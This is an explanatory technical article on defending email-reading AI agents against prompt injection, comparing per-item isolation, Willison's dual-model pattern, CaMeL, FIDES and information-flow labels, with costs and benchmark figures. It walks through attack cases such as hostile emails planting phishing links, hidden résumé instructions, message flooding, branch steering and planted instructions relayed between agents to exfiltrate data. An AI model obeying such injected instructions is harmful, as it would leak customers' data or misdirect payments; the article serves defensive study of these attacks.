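Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "Mount Everest" should count as the same answer. Xiang and colleagues extract the keywords from each answer, count each keyword once per answer and discard the rare ones. A model then writes the final answer from the rest. On three datasets and two small models, prompt injection succeeded in 66% to 100% of cases without the defence and in at most 15% with it. For short answers, a keyword is kept if its count reaches three or a fifth of the number of usable answers, whichever is lower. When five or fewer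 documents yield an answer, a keyword from a single document is therefore kept, which may explain some of the attacks that still succeeded. When listing the day's complaints, the support agent could include only problems that at least three customers mention, even if few customers have written.

A second model is worth adding when the owner asks something nobody wrote code for, such as which customers to call before the weekend. It can have tools if it reads only the owner's request and the checked records. It may still make ordinary mistakes, and strangers have influenced the values it relies on, so the refund function should keep checking that the owner has named the order.

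### The support agent with 20 separate calls

For each customer email, the support agent's model could return a record with five fields.

| Field | Allowed values |
|---|---|
| Topic | Cancellation, fault, billing, delivery or other |
| Urgency | 0, 1, 2 or 3 |
| Asks for a refund | Yes or no |
| Reports the outage | Yes or no |
| Order | A position in the list of the sender's own orders, or none |

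If the sender has two orders, there are 5 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 240 possible records, and the developer can make sure none of them leads to anything dangerous. The software adds the sender's address itself, since it has a record of which email it put in each call. Issue comments need only a topic and an urgency. For alerts, the software can copy the severity and the affected service from the monitoring system's own fields without using a model. The owner's message goes straight to the second step.

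To carry out the owner's request, the second step looks for a record of a refund request for order 1182. The call that reads the customer's email contains nothing from the attacker, so the model could record a question about a late parcel as a refund request only through an ordinary mistake.

Replies are harder to handle safely because they consist of text. The strict solution is to have the model choose from a list of prepared replies. A looser one is to let the call that reads the email draft an answer, which the software sends to the sender without showing it to any other model. That call may see the sender's own orders but nobody else's. If the attacker asks for a phishing link in the reply, the link goes back to the attacker. This works only if the sender's address is genuine, because an attacker who forged a customer's address could make the company send that customer the link. The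 software should therefore use prepared replies for any email that fails DMARC.

| Attacker's aim | All 20 items in one context | One call per item |
|---|---|---|
| Put a phishing link in every reply | Could reach 13 other customers | Could appear only in the reply to the hostile email |
| Obtain another customer's details | The model has them in its context | The call doesn't contain them |
| Have real alerts labelled as tests | Possible | Not possible |
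| Come first in a ranking | Possible | Still possible |
| Inflate the number of complaints | One email may count as several | One email counts once |

### Comparing products and job applicants

An attacker can still get their own item ranked first, because the item's record depends on what the model reads about it, which the attacker controls. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss two tasks of this kind.

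One example is an assistant that recommends products based on customer reviews. A separate call reads each review and notes which of several fixed descriptions it supports, such as "good price" or "easy to use". The reduce step combines the results for each product and recommends the best one. A hostile review can make its own product appear to fit every description, as any glowing review could, but it can't discredit a competitor. Somebody has to choose the descriptions in advance, and a person who knows little about the type of product may leave out what matters. A model can propose the descriptions before it reads any reviews.

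The other task is ranking résumés. A model works out the criteria, then a separate call for each résumé turns it into a form (years of experience, highest degree) or a set of scores. Hidden text in one résumé can no longer make the model reject everyone who worked for a certain company. It can still raise its own applicant's ranking, as the hidden sentences did in the tests by Baxi and colleagues. If a hidden instruction gets the applicant ten out of ten, that applicant comes first or ties for first, even when the model reads each résumé separately.

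Beurer-Kellner and colleagues treat this as a minor problem, since an impressive résumé could have the same effect. That understates it a little, because a recruiter can check an applicant's invented ten years of experience but has no way to verify a score of ten. The form is therefore the better choice, provided someone compares it with the shortlisted applicants' résumés.

Taking the median doesn't work here, because it requires several independent opinions on the same thing. A product may have hundreds of reviewers, but each applicant sends one résumé, and most customers send one email. Separate scores are also coarse. With four levels of urgency, at least four of the 14 emails must share a level, and the software needs another rule, such as time of arrival, to order them.

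### Flooding the agent with messages

Isolation limits what one hostile email can do, but an attacker can still send many. Forty emails from 40 addresses produce 40 valid records of the outage, each marked with the highest urgency. An owner who calls the five customers with the most urgent records might not reach a real one.

Medians and votes both fail once false values outnumber honest ones. In the tests by Xiang and colleagues, the guarantee disappeared when five of the ten documents were hostile. They argue that no method could do better from the documents alone, because a person reading them couldn't tell which side was right either. They consider small numbers of hostile documents realistic for web search, where an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. The later *PRA-RAG* (2026), which also combines answers to resist poisoned texts, makes a similar assumption. By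 default, one of its eight retrieved texts is hostile (20%, rounded down). No search engine filters the messages sent to a public support address, so the attacker decides how many hostile ones arrive.

The developer therefore has to make each extra vote hard to get. The software can count customers who have a paid order instead of counting emails, so that 40 votes require 40 purchases or 40 stolen accounts. It can also report unknown senders separately ("5 customers and 40 unknown senders report an outage") and rank them in their own list. A limit on emails per domain is less useful, because honest customers and attackers use the same large webmail providers.

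### What separate calls cost

Suppose the shared instructions take 3,000 tokens and each message takes 400. Processing 20 messages in one call then uses 3,000 + 20 × 400 = 11,000 input tokens, while processing them in separate calls uses 20 × 3,400 = 68,000, about six times as many.

Most of the extra tokens are the same instructions repeated, and prompt caching lowers the cost of repeating them. The provider stores the start of a prompt after processing it, and charges less when a later call begins with exactly the same text. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the instructions cost as much as 3,000 normal tokens on the first call and 300 on each of the other 19. With the 400 uncached tokens in each call, the total is equivalent to 3,000 + 19 × 300 + 20 × 400 = 16,700 tokens at the normal price.

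Some current models are cheaper than that. As of December 2026, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists cached tokens at a tenth of the normal input price on Claude Haiku 5.5, a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. Storing the text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal price, which raises the earlier figure from 16,700 to 17,450. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists cached tokens at a tenth or a twentieth of the normal price, depending on the model, with the same surcharge for 30 minutes of storage. Google charges a tenth on one of its Gemini Flash models, plus an hourly storage fee.

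At Anthropic's prices, the support agent's 144 runs a day would cost the following for input.

| Model | One batch of 20 per run | 20 separate calls, no caching | 20 separate calls, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.16 | $0.98 | $0.25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $6.34 | $39.17 | $8.41 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $12.67 | $78.34 | $15.18 |

Isolation thus adds between 9 cents and about $2.50 a day, and saving that much is a weak reason to put strangers' emails in the same context. The figures leave out the second step and the models' output. Output tokens cost five times as much as input on these models, so long reasoning before each answer would widen the gap. But an agent that needed ten calls to work through the whole batch, with cached tokens at a tenth of the price, would pay for at least 13,750 + 9 × 1,100 = 23,650 tokens, more than the 20 separate calls.

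The savings depend on some details that are easy to get wrong. With Anthropic's models, the stored text becomes available only when the first response begins, so the software should send one call, wait for the response to start and then send the other 19. If it sends all 20 at once, every call may incur the storage surcharge, for a total of 83,000. The developer also has to place the cache marker at the end of the shared instructions, because a marker after the email would store different text each time. The minimum length for caching also varies by model, from 512 tokens on the newest Claude models to 4,096 on Claude Haiku 4.5, which would process the 3,000 tokens of instructions at full price without reporting an error.

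Work that can wait costs even less. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a 50% discount for requests that the company may process later. The discount combines with caching and would suit a nightly run through bug reports. Xiang and colleagues found that reading ten documents separately on one graphics processor took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as reading them together. Each call was much shorter, so the total time rose by much less than a factor of ten.

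### Tasks that need several messages together

The larger drawback of isolation is lost information. A comment that reads "same here, but only since Tuesday" can't be understood without the one above it. If a customer cancels a subscription at 10:02 and sends a correction at 10:06 that mentions a trial, the model receives a clear cancellation and, separately, a puzzling remark about a trial. If two people report the same bug in different words, a model that processes the reports separately can't match them. An unusual login and a large download may each get a low priority, although together they suggest a break-in. Xiang and colleagues leave open the similar problem of answering questions that depend on several documents, but suggest splitting those questions into simpler ones.

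Better fields can recover some of the connections lost by reading messages separately. If each alert's record includes the machine and the time, code can link alerts about the same machine that occur within ten minutes of each other. If each bug report's record names the affected feature from a list, code can group possible duplicates for a person to check. But the code finds only the kinds of connections that the developer thought of.

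For conversations and corrections, isolating by sender or thread works better than isolating by message. Jacob and colleagues' calendar agent reads a whole email thread in one call, and it scheduled meetings just as well as the unprotected version. The support agent can likewise put all of one customer's emails in a single call, which also reduces the number of calls.

Larger groups usually weaken the protection, because one hostile item can spoil the answer for its whole group. In one of Xiang and colleagues' tests, reading documents separately lowered accuracy by seven percentage points. Reading them in groups of three removed the loss but weakened the guarantee. Grouping by sender avoids much of this trade-off, since several hostile emails from one address spoil only the attacker's own group. For a public issue thread, the developer has to choose between having the model read each comment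 without the rest of the discussion and letting a stranger's comment influence how it reads the others.

Fixed fields also can't carry text that the agent needs word for word and that nobody could list in advance. If a customer writes to change a delivery address, the record can show that the customer wants a change, but it has no field for the new address.

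## Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

An agent can use a new delivery address from a customer's email without showing any of the email to the model that chooses the actions. Ordinary software stores the address under a name, such as `ADDRESS`, and the model outputs an instruction to change the delivery address to `ADDRESS`. The software fills in the real address when it makes the change.

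### Willison's dual-model pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes a complete design for this separation. A planner model chooses the actions and can call tools, but reads only text from trusted sources. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the developer should assume that an attacker could take control of it at any moment. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, runs the tools, calls both models, and stores untrusted text and all of the quarantined model's output in named variables. The planner can pass a variable to a tool or to the quarantined model, but it sees only the variable's name.

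Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to pick from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of them and show it to the planner. Map-reduce relies on such restricted answers, and named variables add a way to pass free text.

In the support agent's batch, the owner's request to "refund order 1182 if the customer has asked" would go through these steps:

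1. The controller gives the planner the owner's message and nothing else from the batch.
2. The planner asks for the record of order 1182 and for any email from that customer. The controller stores them as `ORDER` and `EMAIL` and tells the planner only that they exist.
3. The planner asks the quarantined model whether `EMAIL` requests a refund for order 1182, and allows only "yes" or "no". The controller replaces the name with the email's text and makes the call.
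4. The quarantined model answers "yes". The controller checks that this is a permitted answer and shows it to the planner.
5. The planner calls the refund tool for order 1182. The controller returns the amount in `ORDER` to the card that paid for it.
6. The planner has the quarantined model draft a confirmation, which the controller stores as `REPLY`. The planner then sends `REPLY` to the address in `ORDER` without having read either.

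Suppose the customer's email also contains an instruction to refund order 1190. The quarantined model may try to follow it, but it has no refund tool, so it can only return a wrong answer or a strange reply.

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested a looser split on email, with one agent to read and another to act. They used 649 attacks that had all succeeded against a single agent. Two of them (0.31%) worked against the separate agents. Converting the text to JSON, which strips out persuasive wording, left 14.18% working against a single agent and none against separate agents. Because they selected attacks that worked against a single agent, the results don't show how the split would fare against an attacker who knew about it.

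Willison called the proposal "pretty bad", mainly because it makes an assistant much harder to build. A single programming mistake that shows untrusted text to the planner undoes the protection. The planner also can't reason about anything it can't read, so Jacob and colleagues gave their bug-fixing agent typed facts about each bug report instead of a variable it could only pass along.

Two years later, Willison learned that the pattern also has a security flaw. The planner can choose the right action, but the controller may run it with the wrong input. Suppose the customer's card has expired, so they ask for the refund by bank transfer. The planner has the quarantined model find the account number and store it as `ACCOUNT`. If the email thread includes text from an attacker, the quarantined model may return the attacker's account number instead. The planner can't detect the substitution,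 so the controller pays the attacker.

### How CaMeL works

Edoardo Debenedetti, the first author of the AgentDojo paper, and colleagues described this flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their remedy, CaMeL (short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning"), keeps the two models but has the planner write a complete program before the agent reads any untrusted text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that the program uses a restricted form of Python, a language that models already write well. For order 1182, it might look like this:

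```
order = get_order(1182)
emails = get_emails(sender=order.customer_email)
asked = query_quarantined_model(
    "Do these emails ask for a refund of order 1182?",
    emails, output_type=bool)
if asked:
    refund(order=1182, amount=order.amount)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program one step at a time. When it reaches the call to the quarantined model, it gives that model the emails and accepts only an answer of the type the program specifies, in this case true or false. Other calls might require a number, a date or an email address. The planner doesn't need to see the answer, because the program already states what to do in either case.

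The interpreter also attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds, one for where a value came from and one for who may read it. A value calculated from another inherits its tags, so an account number that the quarantined model found in an email still counts as coming from that email.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the tool, its inputs and their tags, then allows or refuses the call. The support company could allow a refund only if the order number came from the owner's message and the amount and destination came from the order record. The interpreter would then refuse to send a refund to an account number taken from an email, even if the quarantined model had returned it in the right format. A policy on replies could use the other kind of tag to stop the agent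 from sending one customer's address to another.

The condition `if asked` is harder to handle because an email determines whether the refund happens, even though all the refund's inputs are trusted. Under CaMeL's stricter tracking, the interpreter also tracks this dependence on the email, so a policy that required everything a refund depends on to be trusted would block the refund the owner wants. The developer would have to write an exception.

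In Willison's example, a policy may also require the user to approve an email to an unknown address. When an agent runs every ten minutes, day and night, usually nobody is there to give approval, so the software has to refuse the action or hold it until someone is available.

The planner writes the whole program in advance, so it must know what format each tool's output will have. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add a full description of the output format to every tool in their tests. An ordinary agent can work out the format from the first result. But the quarantined model has an easier job than the planner, so it can be smaller and may run on the company's own computers. The provider of the planner model then never receives the customers' emails.

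### Results and costs

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks. A revised version of the CaMeL paper gives 77%, compared with 84% for an agent without a defence. The results vary a good deal between models. With GPT-4o, CaMeL completed 53.6% of tasks when there was no attack, and none of the attacks tested against it succeeded. The median task used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as without it.

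Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compare the GPT-4o figures with those for a much simpler defence, in which another model filters suspicious instructions out of each tool result. The filter also reduced the attack success rate to zero, and the agent completed 74.1% of tasks. These results favour the filter over CaMeL, but they cover only the attacks that were tested, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that the benchmark's attacks are too weak. CaMeL's planner can't obey an instruction in an email, however it is worded, because it never receives the email.

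Other researchers have measured lower completion rates. *SecureClaw* (2026) describes a run of CaMeL's released code, adapted to the full benchmark, in which none of 629 attacks succeeded but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, show how much the results depend on the policies. They ran AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times on each of two models, with the policies on and off. The table excludes attack runs that did not finish.

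| Model | Policies | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

The completion rates are rough because there are only 16 different tasks, but the drop is large and similar for both models. Many banking tasks require the agent to do something that a strict policy forbids, such as paying a bill whose details are in a file. The support agent's refund has the same problem.

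Garby and colleagues also worked out how much of the protection comes from planning first. Of the 144 combinations of task and attack, 97 need a tool call or a file that the program for the user's task would never include. If the user wants a summary of recent payments, for instance, the program contains no step that sends money. Such attacks should fail without any policy. In the other 47, the program contains the steps the attacker needs, and the policies have to stop the attack by checking the inputs.

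Stronger models seem to lose less performance under the restrictions. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without policies on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that one agent divides among four others. The completion rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes this to the time spent writing the program, rewriting it after errors and making extra calls to the quarantined model. Tallam and Miller estimate that processing ten emails could take more than ten seconds. That delay would annoy a customer waiting in a chat but hardly matters to an agent that runs every ten minutes. They also suggest saving programs for common requests so that the planner doesn't write them again. This would suit a support agent, which does much the same work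 on every run.

### Planning when an email starts the run

Both designs begin with a request from a trusted user, but an agent that starts running because an email arrived may have no such request. If a developer gives the planner the email instead, the sender decides what goes into the plan. If the sender is an attacker, the interpreter would run the attacker's program, and only the policies could stop it.

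Peters-Gill and colleagues showed how easily this can happen between agents that each use CaMeL. They asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of some job applicants on Slack. The coordinator got the data from a database agent, whose database also contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator and the database agent both kept to their programs. But the coordinator put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its message to a notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request. The notification agent's planner read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

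Their fix separates each agent's input into a message, which its planner reads, and a set of variables, which only its program can use. The interpreter blocks a message if any part of it came from a tool. In an AgentDojo test adapted for several agents, with 949 attack cases per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without a defence and 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately. Separating the inputs reduced it to zero but lowered completion on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points. An event-driven agent needs the same rule, with the event always arriving as a variable.

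That still leaves the question of who writes the plan. The developer has three main options, which exclude different tasks.

| Source of the plan | What the support agent could do | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed handler for each type of event | Label an email, send a prepared reply, copy an alert's severity | Unforeseen requests and work that combines different types of event |
| A standing plan from the owner | The same, plus a daily summary of everything | Tasks in which a message determines the next steps |
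| Trusted items in the batch | Refund order 1182 | All work in runs without a trusted item |

#### Fixed handlers

With fixed handlers, the developer writes the steps for each type of event in advance, so the handlers don't need a planner. The software selects a handler by how the event arrived, not by anything in its text. For an email, the quarantined model might choose one of five topics, and the handler would then attach the matching label and send the matching reply.

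Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar design, the action-selector pattern, in which a model translates a request into one of several predefined actions and never receives the result. An attacker can still make the model choose the wrong action, so every predefined action must be safe for any sender to trigger.

Handlers are the easiest option to check and the least flexible. A request to send half an order to one address and half to another would need a handler that probably doesn't exist. The agent can pass such emails to a person, but if there are many, the agent saves little work.

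#### A standing plan

The owner can instead write general instructions once, such as "label every email, refund only orders I name, and send me a summary at six". A planner turns them into a program before any messages arrive, someone reviews the program, and the interpreter runs it each time the agent wakes. This also avoids planning again on every run.

A program that will run thousands of times deserves careful checking, and CaMeLoT can do part of this automatically. Nikolaou and colleagues' software converts a program into a map of every path it might take and tests the map against rules in temporal logic, a notation for what must always or eventually happen. One of their rules for payments is

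**AG**(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

**AG** means "at every point on every path". The rule therefore requires that whenever the program sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount comes from untrusted data. Another rule forbids the program from disconnecting a computer from the network until an earlier step has confirmed which computer it is. If a program breaks a rule, CaMeLoT gives the planner an example path that breaks it and prompts it to repair the program. CaMeLoT runs this check before the agent calls any tool. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

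A standing plan must anticipate everything the agent may encounter. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents that operate a computer by clicking on the screen. The planner never sees the screen, so it writes branches for whatever might appear. Its programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for AgentDojo tasks. Roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that a given run didn't use. Even so, the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without the restriction on what the planner sees.

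Planning ahead works worst when the agent has to learn the next step from what it reads. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, wrote 60 tasks of this kind. For example, a checkout page may tell the agent to log in first, and logging in may then require a code from an email. CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in their main comparison, and no attacks succeeded either. GPT-4o without a defence completed 53.3%. The setup may partly explain CaMeL's zero, since *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its own tests on these tasks because they would need extensive custom policies. Still, only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to learn its next step this way, so AgentDojo scores are weak evidence of how a defence would perform in an agent that often has to. *Twin Agent* (2026) raises a similar concern about software engineering, where an agent has to keep revising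 its approach as results come in.

Most support emails need only a few known steps, so the support agent's work is more like AgentDojo's tasks. Investigating alerts is closer to AgentDyn's tasks, because what the agent finds in one log determines where it should look next.

#### Planning from trusted items

The planner can also write a new program on each run using only the trusted items in the batch. On the example run, it would read the owner's message and treat the other 19 items as variables. This lets the owner ask for something new at any time, but many runs contain no message from the owner, so the routine work still needs handlers or a standing plan.

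It also depends on the trusted item containing only the owner's words. Willison warned in 2023 that the pattern fails if an attacker can trick the user into pasting hostile text into a request. The owner of a support desk might do this during normal work by forwarding a customer's email with the comment "please sort this out". The software should give the planner the comment and store the forwarded email as a variable. The comment alone still gives the planner too little information to write a useful program, so the planner should hand the email to the routine plan or ask the owner what to do.

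For the support agent, a standing plan could handle the 14 emails, three comments and two alerts, and a separate program could handle the owner's refund.

### What a fixed plan leaves open

CaMeL's main guarantee is control-flow integrity, which Peters-Gill and colleagues define as keeping the agent to a plan determined only by trusted information. An attacker can't add a step to that plan, but may still influence which branches the agent follows and what values it uses.

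Foerster and colleagues call an attack on the choice of branch "branch steering". Their agents routinely closed cookie notices on websites, so the researchers disguised an advertisement as one. An agent that tried to close it would click the advertisement and open the attacker's site without departing from its program. The support agent has similar weak points. If the quarantined model wrongly classifies a customer's message as a refund request, the program pays the refund. If a standing plan checks whether an alert is only a test, copied text in the alert could produce a false "yes" and send a real alarm to the low-priority list. The developer should therefore consider what would happen if an attacker could choose each branch.

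An attacker can also supply a false value that every rule permits. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker replaces the file with a different payment request. Tracking where the data came from can't reveal that the file's contents are false, and the user has told the agent to trust the file. The CaMeL paper counts this as one of its two successful injections but considers it outside the threats CaMeL is meant to stop. The other was a scoring fault, triggered when the agent quoted a hotel review word for word. Attacks on an agent that Garby and colleagues built succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs, both on this same payment task.

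Some plans also give the attacker control of the steps. When one banking task required the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, CaMeL's planner twice wrote a program that read each instruction and called whichever tool it named. With CaMeL's policies off, the attacker could choose the actions, as in an ordinary agent. The policies blocked this when they were on, but a standing instruction such as "do whatever the customer asks" could lead to the same result, so the planner should never receive one.

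Private data can leak through a step that is part of the plan. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses computer-checked proofs to study an agent that reads an email and private notes and then sends a reply. Without tags, a deceived quarantined model can quote the notes in the reply, and the agent sends them. With CaMeL-style tags, the agent is secure whatever the quarantined model does, provided the attacker can't see the details of refused requests. An attacker who can see the text of a refused reply can read the notes in it. Showing only which tool the policy refused is harmless. The support agent's error messages should therefore never quote a refused reply.

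#### Several items in one quarantined call

Separating the planner from the reader can still leave the items mixed together. If the program gives all 14 emails to the quarantined model and asks for 14 urgency scores, the hostile email again shares a context with the other 13. It can include an instruction to score that email 3 and all the others 0. All 14 scores have the right type, so the program runs as written and gives the owner a false ranking.

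Tallam and Miller recommend processing many items in one call to save money. Their example puts 100 receipts in one prompt and extracts the amount from each. One hostile receipt could then change the other 99 amounts. CaMeL's tags would not help much, because each amount would carry the tags of all 100 receipts. If one sender is untrusted, a policy based on those tags would have to reject all 100 amounts or accept them all, including any false ones.

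The program should instead loop over the items and make a separate quarantined call for each. Garby and colleagues show how to do this in their own programming language for agents. Their example program sets up a conversation once, with instructions for extracting postcodes, then makes a temporary copy for each of three addresses. Each copy receives only one address, and the program discards it after the answer. Each result then depends on a single address, and in CaMeL it would carry only that address's tags.

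Some questions, such as whether two bug reports describe the same fault, still require two untrusted items in the same call. The program can limit the damage by comparing only two reports at a time and using the answer only to suggest a match to a person. A hostile report could then cause false matches between itself and other reports, but it couldn't make the agent close someone else's report or affect a comparison between two other reports.

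## Tracking trust from messages to actions

Even when the support agent follows a fixed program, emails supply some of the program's values and determine which branches it takes. Before the agent issues a refund or sends a reply, the software must identify which messages could have influenced that action. Information-flow control tracks this influence by attaching a label to every piece of data, carrying the labels through every computation, and checking them before each action. CaMeL implements a version of this with its tags.

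### How labels combine

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) cites a 1976 paper by Dorothy Denning for the basic idea of information-flow control. The labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels *a* and *b* have a join, written *a* ⊔ *b*, which is the lowest label at or above both of them. *a* ⊑ *b* means that data labelled *a* may flow to a place labelled *b*.

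The simplest lattice for integrity has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), with T ⊑ U. The simplest one for confidentiality has public (L) and secret (H), with L ⊑ H. A result takes the join of the labels of all its inputs:

label(result) = ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ.

One untrusted input therefore makes the result untrusted, and one secret input makes it secret.

Two levels are too few for a support desk, because all 14 customers would carry the same label, "untrusted". Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe finer labels that list people. An integrity label lists everyone who may have contributed to the data, and a confidentiality label lists everyone who may read it. Suppose the agent summarizes one email from Ana and one from Ben:

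Writers: {Ana} ∪ {Ben} = {Ana, Ben}

Readers: {Ana, company} ∩ {Ben, company} = {company}

Either customer may have distorted the summary, and only the company may see it.

Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The integrity policy allows a consequential action only if the call and all its inputs are trusted. The confidentiality policy allows a call that sends information only if every recipient is permitted to read that information. The confidentiality policy alone wouldn't stop an attacker from triggering an action, but it would limit what the action could reveal.

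This code doesn't interpret the text, so an attacker can't use persuasive wording to reverse a refusal. But a label records only who could have influenced a value, so if the model misreads the owner's message, the resulting mistake is still labeled "trusted".

### Copied text and decisions

A message can influence an action in two ways. In an explicit flow, its content ends up in the action, as when an account number from an email becomes the destination of a payment. In an implicit flow, the message determines whether or how the action happens, but none of its text appears in the action. For example, the condition "if the customer has asked" creates an implicit flow from the customer's email to the refund.

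An agent's decisions can also leak secrets. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who gives an agent a page of real and invented facts about someone and asks it to clean up the page. The agent refuses to delete some entries, and its refusals reveal which facts are real. On an agent connected to live Gmail and Notion accounts, this attack leaked 34.7% of the protected items, even though the agent's model was checking for privacy violations. The paper's defence, FlowSeal, reduced this leak to zero and leaked at most 3.3% of items across all the paper's tests. FlowSeal labels records by where they came from, and code outside the agent's context intercepts every call that writes or shares data. A separate model call then judges whether the proposed output reveals a protected record, and this step can fail.

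Noninterference is the standard that rules out both kinds of flow. Let *t* be the trusted inputs, *u* the untrusted inputs, and *F*(*t*, *u*) the part of the output labelled trusted. A system has noninterference for integrity if

*F*(*t*, *u*) = *F*(*t*, *u*′) for every *t*, *u* and *u*′.

An attacker can then change every untrusted input without changing any trusted output. The same definition works for confidentiality, with secret inputs in place of *u* and the public output in place of *F*. If a model's answers vary at random, the equation must hold for the output probabilities. Xie and Alanwar's separability is the same requirement applied between the items of a batch.

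The support agent can't meet this standard in full, because the owner made one refund depend on a customer's email.

### The worst label in a batch

Software can follow a value from one line to the next in an ordinary program, but it can't tell with certainty which parts of a model's context shaped the output. The safe assumption is that all of them did, so everything the model writes takes the join of all the labels in its context.

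Under this assumption, the support agent can do almost none of its work if it reads its 20 items together. The joined integrity label lists the owner, 14 customers, three commenters and anyone whose text the alerts may have copied. A policy that lets only the owner cause refunds will therefore block the refund for order 1182, although the owner requested it. The agent can't send its replies either. Ana, for example, may read her own email but not the other 13, so the joined label doesn't allow the agent to send her anything it wrote after reading them all.

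The labels are correct in both cases, because the hostile email could have caused the refund and a reply to Ana could quote another customer. But an agent under these rules can do little more than report to the owner.

Even if 95% of items are trusted, about 64% of batches of 20 (1 − 0.95²⁰) will contain at least one untrusted item, assuming items arrive at random. Once the model has read untrusted text, the context's label can't improve for the rest of the run. The agent could carry out the owner's unconditional instructions before opening any email, but the refund for order 1182 depends on an email.

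The solution is to store each item in its own labelled variable and give the planner model only the owner's message. The planner's context then stays trusted, and each value in the refund has its own short list of people who may have influenced it.

| Value | Who may have shaped it |
|---|---|
| The decision to consider a refund | Owner |
| Order number | Owner |
| Amount and card | The company's order system |
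| Whether the customer has asked | That customer |

The refund still needs an exception, as it does under CaMeL's stricter tracking, because it depends on the customer's email. Such an exception is called an endorsement, which is a deliberate decision to treat untrusted data as trusted for one purpose. Here the policy could allow a refund based on a yes-or-no answer read only from that customer's email, provided the owner has named the order. The equivalent step for secrets is called declassification.

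It matters that the quarantined call reads the email alone. If one call reads all 14 emails, its answer is still just yes or no, but any of the 14 senders may have influenced it. A policy that checks only the answer's type would accept it, and the hostile email could trigger the refund. Checking the list of writers as well would block the refund, but that list is correct only if the software has verified the sender's address.

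A value with *n* possible settings carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries one bit, too little to hold an instruction. But an agent that may ask 100 yes-or-no questions about one email could receive 100 bits, enough for a 12-letter word, so the developer should also limit the number of questions. Even one bit can determine whether the agent sends money, so the endorsement is safe only if the company could accept either answer from a dishonest customer.

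### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built these ideas into an agent called FIDES. Its planner chooses one tool call at a time, rather than writing a whole program in advance as CaMeL does. The software tracks the label of the planner's context as it grows.

When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each field with the label of the context. If a field would make the context less trusted or more secret, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The other fields stay visible, so the planner might see an email's date and verified sender but not its subject or body. Willison's pattern hides more, because its planner reads nothing from untrusted messages.

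The planner can do three things with a hidden value:

- Pass it to a tool without reading it.
- Ask an isolated model about it. The answer goes into a new variable, which takes the joined labels of the context and of every variable in the question.
- Open it, which adds its text to the context and its label to everything the planner writes afterwards.

Constrained queries reduce the drawbacks of opening a value. The planner can require the isolated model to answer yes or no, or to choose from a list. FIDES includes the answer's type in its label and orders types by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers to choices from a list to free text. A policy may then endorse an untrusted yes-or-no answer while refusing untrusted text.

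In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. The planner asks the isolated model whether there is a request and reads the answer. If it is "yes", the planner has the isolated model extract the details into another variable, and passes that variable to the calendar tool. The planner never reads the emails, but because one question covers all three, any of the senders could cause a false "yes".

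#### Security results

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using an attack that names the tools the agent should misuse. An ordinary agent carried out 152 injected tasks, while FIDES with its policy checks carried out none. Without the checks, FIDES carried out 21, because nothing stopped the planner from opening a hostile value and then acting.

That zero depends on which attacks were counted as successes. AgentDojo counted three, which Costa and colleagues excluded after inspecting them. Across all the agents they tested, they excluded three kinds of case: attempts that the policy had blocked but the benchmark still counted, actions that the policy allowed, and attacks that changed only the wording of an answer, such as making the agent recommend a certain hotel. FIDES isn't designed to prevent changes of wording, but they would be real failures for an agent that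 writes a daily summary or a ranking.

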